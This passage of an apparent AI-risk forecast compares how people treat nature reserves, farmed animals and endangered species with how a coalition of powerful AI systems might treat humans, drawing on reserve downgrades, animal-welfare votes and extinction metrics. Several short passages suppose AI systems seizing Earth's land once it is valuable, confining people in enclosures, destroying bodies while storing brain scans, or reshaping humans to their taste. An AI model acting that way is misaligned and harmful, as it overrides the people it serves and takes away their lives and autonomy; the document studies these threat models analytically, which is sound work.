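If reserves survive mainly because nobody wants the land, they should be in danger once somebody does. In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019) counted 3,749 times between 1892 and 2018 when governments in 73 countries shrank a reserve, abolished it or loosened its rules. These changes removed about 520,000 square kilometres from protection and weakened the rules on another 1.66 million.

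Industrial-scale extraction and development accounted for 62 per cent of these changes. Many of the others involved land claims or use by local people, and some of those may have corrected past injustices. Of all the changes governments made, 78 per cent came after 2000, though part of that increase must come from better records and more reserves to cut.

The area removed from reserves equals about 2 per cent of the land now conserved, so most reserves have lasted. This is weak evidence that reserves are secure, because most are on land that few people have ever wanted. The count also omits the times a government refused a mining company, so it doesn't measure how often reserves lose protection when their land becomes valuable.

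Governments are still loosening protections on existing reserves. In April 2025, the United States lifted fishing restrictions in a vast marine reserve in the central Pacific. SkyTruth's *Charting Progress, Demanding Action* (2025) calculates that this cut the share of the world's ocean under high or full protection by 0.3 percentage points. A federal judge halted the fishing that August because officials had skipped the required rule-making.

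Yasuní National Park in Ecuador is an unusually clear test of how much other countries would pay to protect a nature reserve, because the government set a price. In 2007, President Rafael Correa offered to leave the oil under one part of the park untouched if other countries paid Ecuador $3.6 billion, about half of what he expected the oil to earn. By 2013 they had paid about $13 million, less than 0.5% of what he had asked for. Correa dropped the plan, and drilling began in 2016.

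In 2023, about 59 per cent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling in the park and leave the remaining oil in the ground, although the government warned that this would cost $1.2 billion a year, or roughly $65 for each person in the country. Like the Californians who voted on eggs, they accepted a cost for everyone that few would have paid on their own. Their vote was for the isolated Indigenous groups who live in the park as well as for its wildlife. Officials closed the first of 247 wells only in 2024 and expected the rest to take at least five years.

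Reserves can also lose their wildlife without any change in the law. A study of more than 160,000 reserves on land, cited in Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026), found that 73 per cent lost habitat between 2003 and 2019, including some that lost very little. The total loss was 1.14 million square kilometres, about a twentieth of the land now conserved. Kendall Jones and colleagues (2018) found that a third of the world's protected land was under intense human pressure, such as from roads, farms and towns.

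Reserves with stricter rules lost less habitat, but Joppa and Pfaff's results suggest that this is partly because their land is steeper and more remote. Better management might help too, although fewer than 7 per cent of protected and conserved areas have any reported assessment of how well their management works. The annual funding shortfall for the 2030 target is $75–150 billion, according to the foreword to the Campaign for Nature assessment. Eco-Business' *Nature funding falls for second year* reports that support for protected and conserved areas fell from more than $1.2 billion in 2023 to $1 billion in 2025.

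### Cheap or valued?

A reserve on cheap land reveals very little about how much people value it. Let v be the value that a government places on keeping a hectare wild, and c the opportunity cost. A government that weighs the two protects the land when:

v > c

If the land could earn only $10 as pasture, protecting it shows only that v is more than $10. It could be $11 or $10,000. An observer learns more only when the cost changes. Suppose someone discovers oil there, which raises c to $1,000. If the government drills, v was between $10 and $1,000, and if it leaves the oil alone, v is probably above $1,000.

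A reserve's survival suggests that people probably value it, but it may survive only because nobody has bothered to call the vote needed to abolish it. A decision to keep a reserve after an open argument about the cost, as in Ecuador in 2023, is much better evidence.

Reserves that were costly from the start are also good evidence. The National Wildlife Refuge System in the United States protects breeding birds, and Joppa and Pfaff note that its refuges tend to be on low-lying, productive land with good soil. The government chose the land that the birds needed, even though farmers could have used it. But hunters have helped to pay for the refuges since 1934 by buying a compulsory "duck stamp", so some of the money comes from people who want to keep shooting ducks.

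The cases suggest that governments protect large areas that have little value for other uses, and keep most of what they protect. They are much less willing to set aside valuable land, and they often give way when industry wants a reserve. Protection usually slows habitat loss by a moderate amount in the areas it covers.

If AI systems behaved in the same way, their early treatment of people would be weak evidence of how they would act later. A coalition that had no use for the Earth might leave it alone at first, then take it once its land or energy became valuable. People also tend to live on low, flat land close to roads, which is the land governments have been least willing to give up for other species. If AI systems wanted that land too, a coalition that chose reserves as humans do might set aside mountains and deserts for people.

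## Farmed animals: concern against an everyday benefit

Most nature reserves are on land that people had little use for, so protecting it took little from them. Farmed animals are at the other extreme. Most people say they care how these animals live, but most also eat meat, eggs or milk nearly every day.

### Growth in numbers and in law

Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. About 76 billion are chickens, compared with fewer than 7 billion in 1961, when its records begin. Population growth explains only part of the increase, because the number of chickens killed per person also rose:

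- 1961: 6.6 billion chickens ÷ 3.1 billion people ≈ 2 each
- 2023: 76 billion chickens ÷ 8.1 billion people ≈ 9 each

In the United States, the number of chickens raised for meat rose from about 600 million in 1950 to more than 9 billion. Intensive farming made chicken cheap, and people ate more of it, partly in place of beef. One steer yields more meat than a hundred chickens, so that switch greatly increased the number of animals killed.

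Governments record fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate the number from typical sizes. Alison Mood and colleagues estimate the number of farmed fish in 2019 at 78 to 171 billion, about nine times as many as in 1990. They estimate that fishing fleets caught between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish in an average year.

The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies social change, estimates that 99 per cent of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, as do about three quarters of farmed land animals worldwide. The American figure is based on farm size, so it does not measure how any particular farm treats its animals.

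Welfare law grew over the same decades. Congress passed a humane slaughter act in 1958, and the European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012. Vukina and colleagues note that 11 US states have adopted 19 measures on the welfare of farmed animals, 10 of which concern hens.

But these laws do not cover most farmed animals. The 1958 act does not protect poultry. California's Proposition 12 covers laying hens, breeding pigs and calves raised for veal, but not chickens raised for meat, which are the great majority of the land animals Americans eat. None of the laws limits how many animals farmers may raise.

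### Half the public against slaughterhouses

In 2017, the Sentience Institute asked roughly 1,100 American adults whether they agreed with statements about farming. Forty-nine per cent supported a ban on factory farming, and 47 per cent supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Nearly everyone in the country eats meat, so people found these figures hard to believe.

The agricultural economist Bailey Norwood repeated the slaughterhouse question in January 2018 in a monthly food survey at Oklahoma State University, and again about 47 per cent agreed. He then asked those supporters whether they had realised that slaughterhouses are where livestock become meat, and that without them they could not eat it. Of these, 73 per cent said yes. If the others are left out, support falls to:

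0.47 × 0.73 ≈ 34 per cent

Even that is probably too high. People tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and few admit they did not understand a question they have just answered. When the research group Rethink Priorities explained what a ban would involve, fewer than one in five Americans supported closing slaughterhouses.

Many people are also mistaken about what they are buying. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 75 per cent said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals, which is hard to reconcile with the share of animals on factory farms. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a later survey in which 3,000 people guessed, on average, that about 60 per cent of animals were in intensive systems.

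Asking AI systems about their concern for people may not measure it reliably, because a system could endorse a ban on harming people without having considered what the ban would rule out.

### Results at the ballot box

In binding votes, limits on confinement usually pass, but attempts to end a kind of farming usually fail. The table gives the main results.

| Vote | What it required | Yes vote | Main cost |
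|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | Room for hens, sows and veal calves to turn around | 63% | About $22 a person per year for eggs, once a later law covered imports |
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Similar, and applied to sales | 78% | Dearer eggs and pork |
| California, 2018 (Proposition 12) | No sale of caged eggs, or of pork and veal from tightly confined animals | 63% | About $34 a person per year for eggs, plus dearer pork |
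| Switzerland, 2022 | Organic-level standards for all farmed animals within 25 years, including imports | 37% | Animal products 20–40% dearer, according to opponents |
| Denver, 2024 | No slaughterhouses in the city | 36% | Closure of one lamb plant with about 160 workers |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | No large intensive farms | 15% | Closure or shrinking of about 20 farms |
| Berkeley, California, 2024 | No large intensive farms | About 60% | None, because the city had no such farms |

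Surveys predict votes on modest reforms fairly well. Farm Sanctuary's *Don't Let Factory Farms Silence Voters*, a campaign page, puts national support for bans on cruel confinement at eight in ten, not far above the Massachusetts result. Surveys predict votes on abolition much less accurately. Denver is more liberal than the country, yet support for closing slaughterhouses in its vote was 11 points below the national survey figure.

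Price probably explains much of the Swiss result. The country had got rid of battery cages three decades earlier, so its voters had some concern for hens. But the 2022 proposal would have made a large part of everyone's diet more expensive.

The benefit of eating meat cannot explain why Denver voters rejected a slaughterhouse ban, because shoppers there could have kept buying lamb from elsewhere at much the same price. Under the ban, 160 identifiable people would have lost their jobs, and another plant would probably have killed the lambs instead. Voters could reasonably see a certain loss to their neighbours and little gain for the animals. The same was true in Sonoma County, where family farmers led the opposition to a similar measure. Another such measure passed easily in Berkeley because nobody there had anything to lose.

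Californians twice accepted a small sacrifice for farmed animals, so the votes do not prove that people refuse any sacrifice for them. Proposition 12 added $34 a year to the average egg bill. That was about 0.05 per cent of the average Californian's income in 2018, or about 500 times Christiano's threshold of a millionth. The vote was binding and concerned the treatment of the animals themselves. Some voters may have been expressing a view without weighing the cost, but the majority has had to pay it since.

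### What the reforms cost

In *Voter and consumer evaluation of restrictions on farm animal management practices*, Bovay and Sumner (2013) calculated the cost of California's 2008 measure from a price difference of about $1 a dozen. At that difference, better housing cost $21 per hen per year. The average Californian ate the eggs of slightly more than one hen, so the total for 37 million people was roughly $800 million a year. Californians were already choosing to pay about $29 million a year extra for eggs from better-housed hens, so they voted to spend nearly 28 times as much as they were spending as shoppers.

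The hens may not have gained as much as voters hoped. Hens in barns have more freedom but face a higher risk of attack by other hens, so Bovay and Sumner write only of "perceived" animal welfare.

Banning a farming method can also raise prices by less than the premium on niche products would suggest. Cage-free eggs cost 56 per cent more than ordinary white eggs in the American supermarket data that Bovay and Sumner used. When the European Union banned battery cages, average wholesale egg prices rose by 26 per cent. The comparison is loose, since farmers could still use larger "enriched" cages, but shops may also charge smaller margins on a product that everyone buys.

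Pork is more contentious. RFD-TV's *Supreme Court rejects Prop-12 petition from the Iowa Pork Producers Association* cites studies in which pork prices in California rose by 20 per cent after the rules took effect. Proposition 12 covers whole cuts such as chops and bacon but not sausages or ready meals, so the average household's spending on pork probably rose by less.

In a brief against the Massachusetts law, 24 states estimated that raising a sow costs up to $3,400 under the rules, compared with $1,600 to $2,500 without them, according to The New Lede's *Supreme Court denies pork industry appeal of animal welfare law* (2026). The Massachusetts attorney general replied that the challengers had offered no evidence of enormous costs. Even if the 24 states are right, the extra $900 to $1,800 is spread over all of a sow's piglets. If 50 of them go to market, an illustrative number, the added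 cost is $18 to $36 per pig.

Once a reform is in place, people seem reluctant to give it up for lower prices. The survey of 3,000 people asked residents of California, Massachusetts and Nevada how much cheaper eggs would have to be before they would vote to bring cages back. Nearly a third said they would refuse at any price. The survey then asked this group to guess how other residents would answer. With those guesses included, the average saving required was 37 to 39 per cent of the current price. Cage-free eggs cost farmers only 8 to 19 per cent more to produce, so the researchers concluded that egg producers could not cut prices enough to win such a vote.

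Their conclusion may be too reassuring. Californians who would name a price wanted to save $1.34 a dozen on average. Before the ban, caged eggs in the state's supermarkets were $1.37 a dozen cheaper than cage-free ones. If that difference returned, many of these people might accept the saving. The question was also hypothetical, and the survey left out people who do not buy eggs.

In early 2025, bird flu killed tens of millions of hens and egg prices reached record levels. Nevada suspended its cage-free rule for 120 days. Fortune (2025) reported that the federal government blamed California's rules for high prices nationwide, while the campaign group Humane World for Animals blamed the flu and other factors. The campaigners had the better argument, since prices also rose sharply in states with no such rules and fell again as flocks recovered. But Nevada's decision suggests that concern for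 hens can give way quickly in a shortage, whatever caused it.

### Farms across the border

A welfare rule that applies only to local farms may do little for animals. California's 2008 measure regulated hens kept in the state, but the state had only 20 million hens, while Californians ate the eggs of 38 million. Bovay and Sumner argue that under this measure alone, production would have moved out of state, and that the typical supporter did not realise this. In 2010, legislators extended the standard to all eggs sold in California.

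Britain banned the narrow stalls that confine pregnant sows in 1999, more than a decade before the European Union restricted them. But it still allowed imports of pork from farms that used the stalls, and shops sold this pork while Britain's breeding herd shrank by nearly half over the next ten years. Disease and a strong currency also hurt British farmers, so the ban was only one cause of the decline.

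An AI coalition would have the same difficulty if only some of its members agreed to spare people, because harmful work could move to the others. A rule about what members may accept from one another would be more effective, as California's rule on sales was, but members would need a way to check how distant partners behave.

### Why the pork industry keeps losing

Concentrated industries usually have an advantage over a law's scattered supporters. Suppose that a welfare law costs pork producers $300 million a year and that each of 40 million Californians values it at $10. The law is worth $400 million to its supporters, but hardly any of them would spend a day defending it. Smithfield and JBS control 40 per cent of American pig production, according to the Center for Humane Economy's campaign fact sheet *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026). If they bore the same share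 of the cost, they would together lose $120 million a year and could easily justify hiring a team of lobbyists.

This helps explain where the laws exist. Iowa, Minnesota and North Carolina raise the most pigs, and none lets citizens put a new law on the ballot. In states that do, voters can bypass legislators whom the industry has won over.

The industry then has to get the laws overturned, and so far the courts have not done so. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 by five votes to four. According to The Cattle Range's *Supreme Courts Upholds Proposition 12; Leaves door open for Future Challenges* (2023), many people saw Justice Brett Kavanaugh's partial dissent as a possible roadmap for later cases. Producers have since brought several. In June 2025, the Court turned down a case from the Iowa Pork Producers Association (SCOTUSblog, *Iowa Pork Producers Association v. Bonta*).

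Triumph Foods, a pork processor, argued that federal meat inspection law overrides the state rules. A federal judge dismissed its case against California on 2 March 2026, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Triumph Foods, LLC v. Rob Bonta et al*. That summer, the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's case against Massachusetts, which left an appeals court's ruling for the state in place. Because the Supreme Court did not rule on whether the law is valid, another appeals court could still disagree.

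The federal government also failed in its challenge to California's egg rules. It sued in July 2025, arguing that a federal law on egg inspection overrides the state's cage rules. In March 2026, Judge Mark Scarsi dismissed the suit because the government had not shown that the rules injured it, Agri-Pulse reported. He did not decide which law prevails. The government has brought a similar suit against Michigan, according to National Law Review's *District Court Rules that DOJ Has No Standing* (2026).

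In Congress, the pork industry backed a provision known as Save Our Bacon, which would cancel state bans on selling pork from tightly confined pigs when the pigs come from other states. According to Pork Business' *Pork Producers "Deeply Disappointed" by Stalled 2026 Farm Bill*, the House passed a farm bill containing the provision by 224 votes to 200 in April 2026. The vote was on the whole bill, so it does not show how many members supported this part.

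Such a bill needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to pass. John Boozman, the Republican who chairs the Senate's agriculture committee, said he could not get enough votes with the provision included, according to RFD-TV's *Boozman Explains Why Prop 12 Was Left Out*. Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from the farm state of Kansas, withdrew his support in June, as Chipman reported in *Marshall pulls support for bill to end California's Prop 12*. In early December, a group of House Republicans warned that pressing for the provision could wreck the deal, according to SEJ's *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026).

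Negotiators unveiled a farm bill compromise on 6 December without a provision to override state laws, *Farm Bill Deal Reached* (Farm Policy News, 2026) reported. Attempts to override state laws through the 2014 and 2018 farm bills also failed. Congress had not yet voted on the new bill, which would be the first full farm bill since 2018, as Higham notes in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (2026).

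A similar rider had saved the Tellico Dam in 1979, when few legislators cared enough to fight it. This time, organised animal groups and part of the industry opposed the provision. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who helped found a group that opposes it, gets about 5 per cent more for pigs he sells in California. He told Moynihan that he could lose that market (*'If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market'*, 2026). California's egg farmers had also joined the federal egg case to defend the state's rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. The State of California*.

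Producers who have paid to change their barns want their competitors to face the same rule, so a law that starts with slight public concern can gain defenders who care mainly about money. Protection for people might last longer in an AI coalition if some members had already adapted to it and would lose from its repeal. The 60-vote requirement in the Senate also helped the animals, because the state laws were already in force and would remain so unless Congress agreed to remove them.

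### Company pledges and Europe's cages

Companies have changed many hens' living conditions without a public vote. From about 2015, campaigners persuaded hundreds of American food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, in most cases by 2025. The cage-free share of the country's laying hens rose from about 4 per cent in 2010 to 40 per cent in 2024 and 45 per cent in 2025.

States that ban the sale of eggs from caged hens have a little under a quarter of the US population. If their residents eat as many eggs as other Americans, these laws would account for roughly half of the 2025 share. Pledges and ordinary demand presumably account for the rest.

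The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that campaign for these pledges, reports that companies worldwide have fulfilled 92 per cent of those due by 2024. This count gives a small hotel chain the same weight as a huge retailer. McDonald's completed its American switch early, but Walmart, the country's largest grocer, fell behind its 2025 goal, and the supermarket chain Kroger lowered its goal to about 70 per cent by 2030. Restaurants can hide the few extra cents in the price of a breakfast, but a supermarket that removes cheap eggs may lose customers to a rival that keeps them.

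Pledges on chickens raised for meat have done worse. They call for slower-growing breeds and more space, which would raise the cost of producing a kilogram of chicken by about 37 per cent, according to a study for the European poultry industry, which had an interest in a high estimate. Even a much smaller increase would make these pledges more expensive to keep than those on cage-free eggs, but they would also help many more animals. In late 2025, KFC, Nando's, Burger King and other chains in Britain abandoned the pledge together.

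After 1.4 million people signed a petition against cages for farmed animals, the European Commission promised in 2021 that it would propose a phase-out, and set itself a deadline of the end of 2023 for the proposal. The European Parliament had backed the idea by 558 votes to 37. Food prices then rose steeply, livestock groups lobbied against the plan, and the Commission missed its deadline. The petition's organisers took the Commission to court in 2024. A new Commission revived the plan and consulted the public in 2025, but a proposal is only the first stage of making European law, and the larger "enriched" cages remain legal in most member states.

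Even so, about three fifths of the Union's laying hens already live outside cages, because some countries have their own bans and many supermarkets no longer sell caged eggs. These governments and shops have made a general ban cheaper for everyone else, which should make it easier to pass.

### Does slight concern lose, or win slowly?

One reading of this record is that people who are only slightly concerned about animals won't give up any benefit they enjoy every day. In support of this reading, the number of chickens killed per person has quadrupled during sixty years of campaigns and laws. The reforms that succeeded let people go on eating the same foods. When a proposal threatened to make those foods much more expensive, as in Switzerland, it lost badly.

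A more hopeful reading is that people gradually act on their concern for animals as substitutes get cheaper. For decades, farmers killed newly hatched male chicks because they neither lay eggs nor grow fast enough to sell as meat. Germany banned the practice from 2022, after companies had developed machines that identify male eggs before they hatch, at a cost of a cent or two for each egg sold. The public had disliked the practice before this cheap alternative existed. The number of animals farmed for fur also fell, from about 140 million in 2014 to about 20 million in 2023, as fashion companies dropped fur and several countries banned its production. But fur was never an everyday need, and warm substitutes had long been available.

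This reading has not yet been fairly tested with meat. Plant-based products make up only about 1 per cent of American retail meat sales, and their sales have fallen since 2021. But they usually cost more than the meat they imitate, and many buyers find them worse. Their failure shows that most people will not pay extra for a product they like less, and leaves open what people would do if a substitute tasted the same and cost less.

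Even then, those who profit from the old product can obstruct the new one. Florida, Alabama, Texas and several other states have banned the sale of meat grown from animal cells before it was cheap enough to threaten ranchers. The whaling industry had no comparable success against petroleum, perhaps because the new fuel spread before whalers could organise against it.

The evidence fits the view that people accept reforms up to some limit on cost better than the view that concern for animals always loses. People have accepted reforms that cost them tens of dollars a year, and have mostly rejected those that would cost much more or put identifiable neighbours out of work. Cheaper substitutes bring more reforms under that limit, so concern for animals may eventually prevail even on meat. Nobody knows how long that would take, and a chicken raised for meat lives for about six weeks. If AI systems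 treated people in this way, people could spend their whole lives waiting for the sacrifice needed to treat them well to become small enough.

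## Deciding what counts as a good outcome

A farmed chicken has a short and crowded life, but chickens as a species are in no danger of dying out. Whether people have treated chickens well therefore depends on whether we judge by the lives of individual birds or the survival of the species. The choice of measure matters just as much for wild animals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) reports that about 2 per cent of marine mammal species have died out since the 1850s, while the total weight of marine mammals, which include whales and seals, has fallen by about 70 per cent. Counting only extinctions would miss most of that decline.

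A forecaster who says that people would "survive" under powerful AI systems could mean something like either of these.

### Species that still exist

Humans' treatment of other species looks best when judged by how many species survive. *Circling the drain*, a 2022 review of the extinction crisis, cites records showing that slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species have died out, or died out in the wild, over about 520 years. Biologists know of more than 70,000 vertebrate species, so the recorded loss is about 1 per cent. The true loss is larger, especially among small invertebrates that nobody was monitoring. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* puts the present rate of extinction at no less than 100 times the rate before humans.

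Deliberate protection has kept the number of extinctions down. In *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021), Bolam, Mair and colleagues began with endangered bird and mammal species that had fallen below 250 adults at some point since 1993. They narrowed the list to 60 species that conservation might have saved. Specialists then estimated the chance that each species would have vanished from the wild by 2020 if all conservation work had stopped in 1993. They discussed the results and revised their estimates anonymously.

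The team concluded that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 extinctions. The lower figure includes only species for which the typical estimate was at least 90 per cent, and the higher one includes every species above 50 per cent. Over the same period, 15 birds and mammals did die out or probably did. Without conservation, the total would have been about three to four times as high:

- lower estimate: (15 + 28) ÷ 15 ≈ 2.9
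- higher estimate: (15 + 48) ÷ 15 = 4.2

The specialists all co-wrote the paper, and people who work in conservation may overrate what it achieves. But the team assumed that conservation had saved none of the species left off the list, which lowers the estimate.

However, the definition of "prevented" is generous. Nine of the 28 most certain cases are species that lived only in captivity at some point in the period, such as Père David's deer and the Guam kingfisher. The team counted them automatically because they would not exist without captive breeding. By this standard, an AI coalition that kept a few hundred people in an enclosure would count as having prevented human extinction.

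The 1 per cent loss also can't be read as a 1 per cent chance of human extinction, because most vertebrates are small fish, frogs, lizards and birds that never competed with people for anything. The species most like modern humans did much worse. Neanderthals and several other kinds of human were alive 100,000 years ago, and all of them disappeared as modern humans spread. Researchers still argue about how far modern humans caused this, and some genes from these extinct groups survive in people today.

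### How many animals are left

A species' population usually shrinks long before the species dies out. The Living Planet Index, which WWF publishes with the Zoological Society of London, tracks the size of monitored vertebrate populations around the world. Its latest edition reports an average decline of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022, yet about half of the populations were stable or growing.

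These two facts are compatible because the index averages rates of change and does not add up animals. It uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the rates together and takes a root. Suppose that one population grows from 1,000 animals to 1,200, and another shrinks from 100 to 10. The first has changed by a factor of 1.2 and the second by a factor of 0.1:

√(1.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.35

The average decline is 65 per cent, even though one of the two populations grew and the total number of animals rose from 1,100 to 1,210. *The 2024 Living Planet Index reports a 73% average decline* (Our World in Data, 2024) therefore warns against headlines claiming that the world has lost 73 per cent of its wildlife. In the 2024 index, 50 per cent of the populations were shrinking, 43 per cent were growing and 7 per cent were stable.

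Some of the reported decline may come from the method. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, examined an earlier edition, which gave a decline of 69 per cent. One problem arises when researchers have counted a population only twice. For example, researchers surveying a stable group of three animals might count three and then five in one pair of surveys, and three and then one in another. The errors are equal in size, but the index treats them as a rise by a factor of 5/3 and a fall by a factor of 3, which average out to a decline of about 25 per cent.

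A few early records can also have a large effect, because each year's value builds on the one before. In the 1970s, four counts of a single viper population represented all the reptiles and amphibians of Europe and northern Asia. The index for the region's vertebrates ended 17 per cent below its starting value with the viper included, and 72 per cent above it with the viper left out. The people who run the index have since dropped that population, but Toszogyova and colleagues found that another single population still represented the same group.

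They conclude only that the world needs a better measure, not that wildlife is doing well. *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* points out that steep declines come before extinctions, so the index is still useful as an early warning, although it doesn't measure how many animals are left.

A similar index for people might treat each country as one population and give every country equal weight. The average could then fall sharply because several small countries had emptied, even if most people were safe. It could also fall only slightly if India and China had lost half their people while small countries had grown. Finding out whether most people would survive therefore requires a count of individuals.

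### Weighing mammals

Biomass, the total weight of a group of living things, comes closer to a count. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute in Israel, where Greenspoon did the research, estimates that wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, a fall of 70 per cent. The paper's abstract says only that the total has more than halved and that the early figures rely on limited data.

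Livestock and pets now make up 59 per cent of all mammals by weight, humans 36 per cent and wild mammals 5 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The world's dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. The estimate for wild mammals could be off by a few percentage points, but their share is certainly well below a tenth.

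This measure favours large animals. A single blue whale weighs as much as several million mice, and deer and boars account for almost half the weight of wild land mammals, Our World in Data reports. Hundreds of small species could vanish without much effect on the total.

The verdict also depends on the starting date. Wild mammals had already lost much of their biomass by 1850, and Our World in Data estimates that it has fallen by roughly 85 per cent over the last 100,000 years. But marine mammals have recovered moderately in recent decades, so a record of them that began when commercial whaling stopped would show improvement.

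Measured by total weight, domesticated animals do extremely well. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627, even though Polish kings had protected the last herd. Cattle now make up 38 per cent of all mammal biomass. A coalition of AI systems could likewise keep a very large number of people, or beings descended from people, because it had a use for them.

### Living as they would choose

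None of these measures includes what the animals want. No institution publishes an index of animals' preferences, and one would be hard to construct, but researchers can learn some of an animal's preferences by offering it choices. Georgia Mason and colleagues (2001) put various resources behind weighted doors for mink from fur farms. The mink pushed hardest to reach a pool of water, which fur farms do not normally provide, and losing access to it raised their stress hormones about as much as going without food.

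A rough indication of how many animals live under their own direction comes from the biomass figures. Leaving people out, the share of mammals by weight that are livestock or pets is:

59 ÷ (59 + 5) ≈ 92 per cent

This slightly exaggerates human control, because the figure includes stray dogs and some cattle that roam large ranges. But people decide where most of these animals live, whether they breed and when they die.

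The other 8 per cent are free of this control, but that doesn't mean they live well. Most wild animals produce many more young than can survive, and a large share of those young starve, fall ill or get eaten. People value running their own lives partly because it helps them avoid such fates. A coalition that gave people independence on land too poor to feed them would do well on this measure but still treat them badly.

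### The same scores for people

The table sets each measure beside the human outcome that it most resembles.

| What one counts | Result for other species | Closest human outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Species that still exist | About 1% of known vertebrates lost in five centuries | Some people survive, perhaps only in captivity |
| Wild populations | Average decline of 73% since 1970, with about half stable or growing | Some communities do well while others almost disappear |
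| Biomass of wild mammals | Down about 70% since the 1850s | About 2.5 billion people remain out of 8.3 billion |
| Animals living under their own direction | About 8% of non-human mammals by weight | A small minority run their own affairs |

The 2.5 billion figure only illustrates scale. A population can shrink because its members die early or because they have fewer young, and biomass figures do not distinguish between the two. The difference matters greatly for people, because births can decline slowly without anyone dying early.

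All four measures leave out the survival of particular individuals. Apart from a few tortoises, whales and other long-lived creatures, every animal alive in 1850 is dead, and nobody counts this as a failure of conservation. But people who ask whether humanity would survive usually also want to know whether they and their families would. "Most people survive" is a claim about individuals, and the record of species and populations contains little evidence about it. The evidence that does exist is not encouraging, since it comes from conservation programmes that cull some animals to save others.

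Some outcomes are hard to classify even with a clear measure. Soares and Christiano discussed a case in which an AI destroys people's bodies but stores scans of their brains and runs them later. Soares thought most people would call this death. Christiano agreed that the distinction matters if an AI would spend only a trillionth of its resources on people, but thought that at a billionth, nobody would need to die. Biologists have a similar convention for animals. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls a species fully extinct when it is gone from everywhere except holding facilities.

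### What keepers change

A further difficulty is that people often change the animals they keep. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI would change people too. Their example is the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat their way through living animals. They suggest that people with enough technology would not preserve it as it is, and might alter the larvae to release an anaesthetic or make the fly lay its eggs in plants. An AI that found some human states of mind equally repellent might produce a new breed of people without music or loneliness.

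Domestic animals are the clearest evidence for this. At eight weeks, a modern broiler chicken weighs more than four times as much as one from a 1957 breed raised on the same feed, and many modern broilers have trouble walking. But breeders changed chickens to make meat cheaper, so the example is better evidence of how people treat animals they use than of how they treat animals they care for.

Bulldogs are better evidence, because people keep them out of affection. Breeders have given them such large heads and narrow hips that vets in Britain deliver more than 80 per cent of litters by caesarean. Many bulldogs also struggle to breathe because of their flat faces. Most owners would spend a good deal to keep their own dog alive. That concern is much stronger than the slight concern this forecast assumes, yet it has not stopped people from breeding bulldogs to suit human taste in ways that harm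 the dogs.

Conservationists usually try to avoid such changes. Zoos pair animals so that a captive population keeps as much of its original genetic variety as possible. Captivity changes the animals anyway. The Hawaiian crow has depended on captive breeding since the last wild birds disappeared in 2002. Researchers compared recordings of wild and captive crows and found that the captive birds gave fewer alarm calls and no longer used the calls with which wild pairs had defended their territories. Nobody wanted the birds to lose these calls, but in captivity they had no territory to defend.

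When people save a species, they also decide whether to save the species that live on it. When biologists caught the last California condors, they treated the birds for parasites and wiped out a species of louse that lived on no other bird. The condor's rescue is one of the greatest successes under the Endangered Species Act, and almost nobody minded that the louse went extinct. Kaebnick and colleagues mention the louse as an example of how conservationists implicitly rank some species above others.

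### Removing a species on purpose

Since the 1950s, governments have fought the screwworm by rearing huge numbers of the flies, sterilising them with radiation and dropping them from aircraft. Wild females that mate with sterile males produce no young, so the population collapses. The method cleared the fly from North America and most of Central America, with almost no public opposition.

The screwworm fly has since come back. The United States last beat it in 1966, and a new outbreak could last for decades (Lozano Carver, 2026, *The U.S. last beat screwworm in 1966*). By late November 2026 it was spreading across the American Southwest, and a shortage of sterile flies was hampering the response (Davies, 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*).

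Genetic engineering could make eradication cheaper and more complete. Scientists have developed a strain in which females survive only if they get the antibiotic tetracycline. Breeders can withhold the drug from the flies they plan to release, so that only males emerge. Males need less radiation than females to become sterile, which leaves them healthier and more likely to mate. If breeders skipped the radiation, the males would pass on the trait, which would kill their female descendants for a few generations. A gene drive, which makes nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit a chosen gene, could spread the trait much further, but none is ready for use in screwworms yet.

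Kaebnick and his 18 co-authors, including ethicists, biologists and social scientists, asked whether people may use such tools to wipe out a species. Most of them found the argument for eradicating the screwworm compelling. The fly causes great suffering to livestock, wild animals and sometimes people. Its disappearance from North and Central America did no known ecological damage, and its return suggests that only global eradication would last. The main argument against eradication is that a species has value simply because it is a species, which many philosophers dispute.

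They were more reluctant about the mosquitoes that carry malaria, although the disease kills more than half a million people a year. Ending malaria requires eradicating the parasite that causes it, but the mosquito could survive. One proposal would use a gene drive to alter the insects so they could no longer carry the parasite. This closely resembles the editing that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Here, though, editing is the merciful option, because another plan would use a gene drive to make the mosquito population crash.

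Rats and mice got even more protection. They threaten rare birds on many islands, and a gene drive could remove them from those islands more humanely than poison. But Kaebnick and colleagues would not accept a gene drive that carried more than a negligible risk of wiping out the whole species, and they know of no other commentator who would.

The group concludes that deliberate extinction may be acceptable, but only in extremely rare cases. That is surprising restraint towards animals that most people dislike. Some of it may have come easily because the group was not paying for the alternatives, several of which require money that poor countries do not have.

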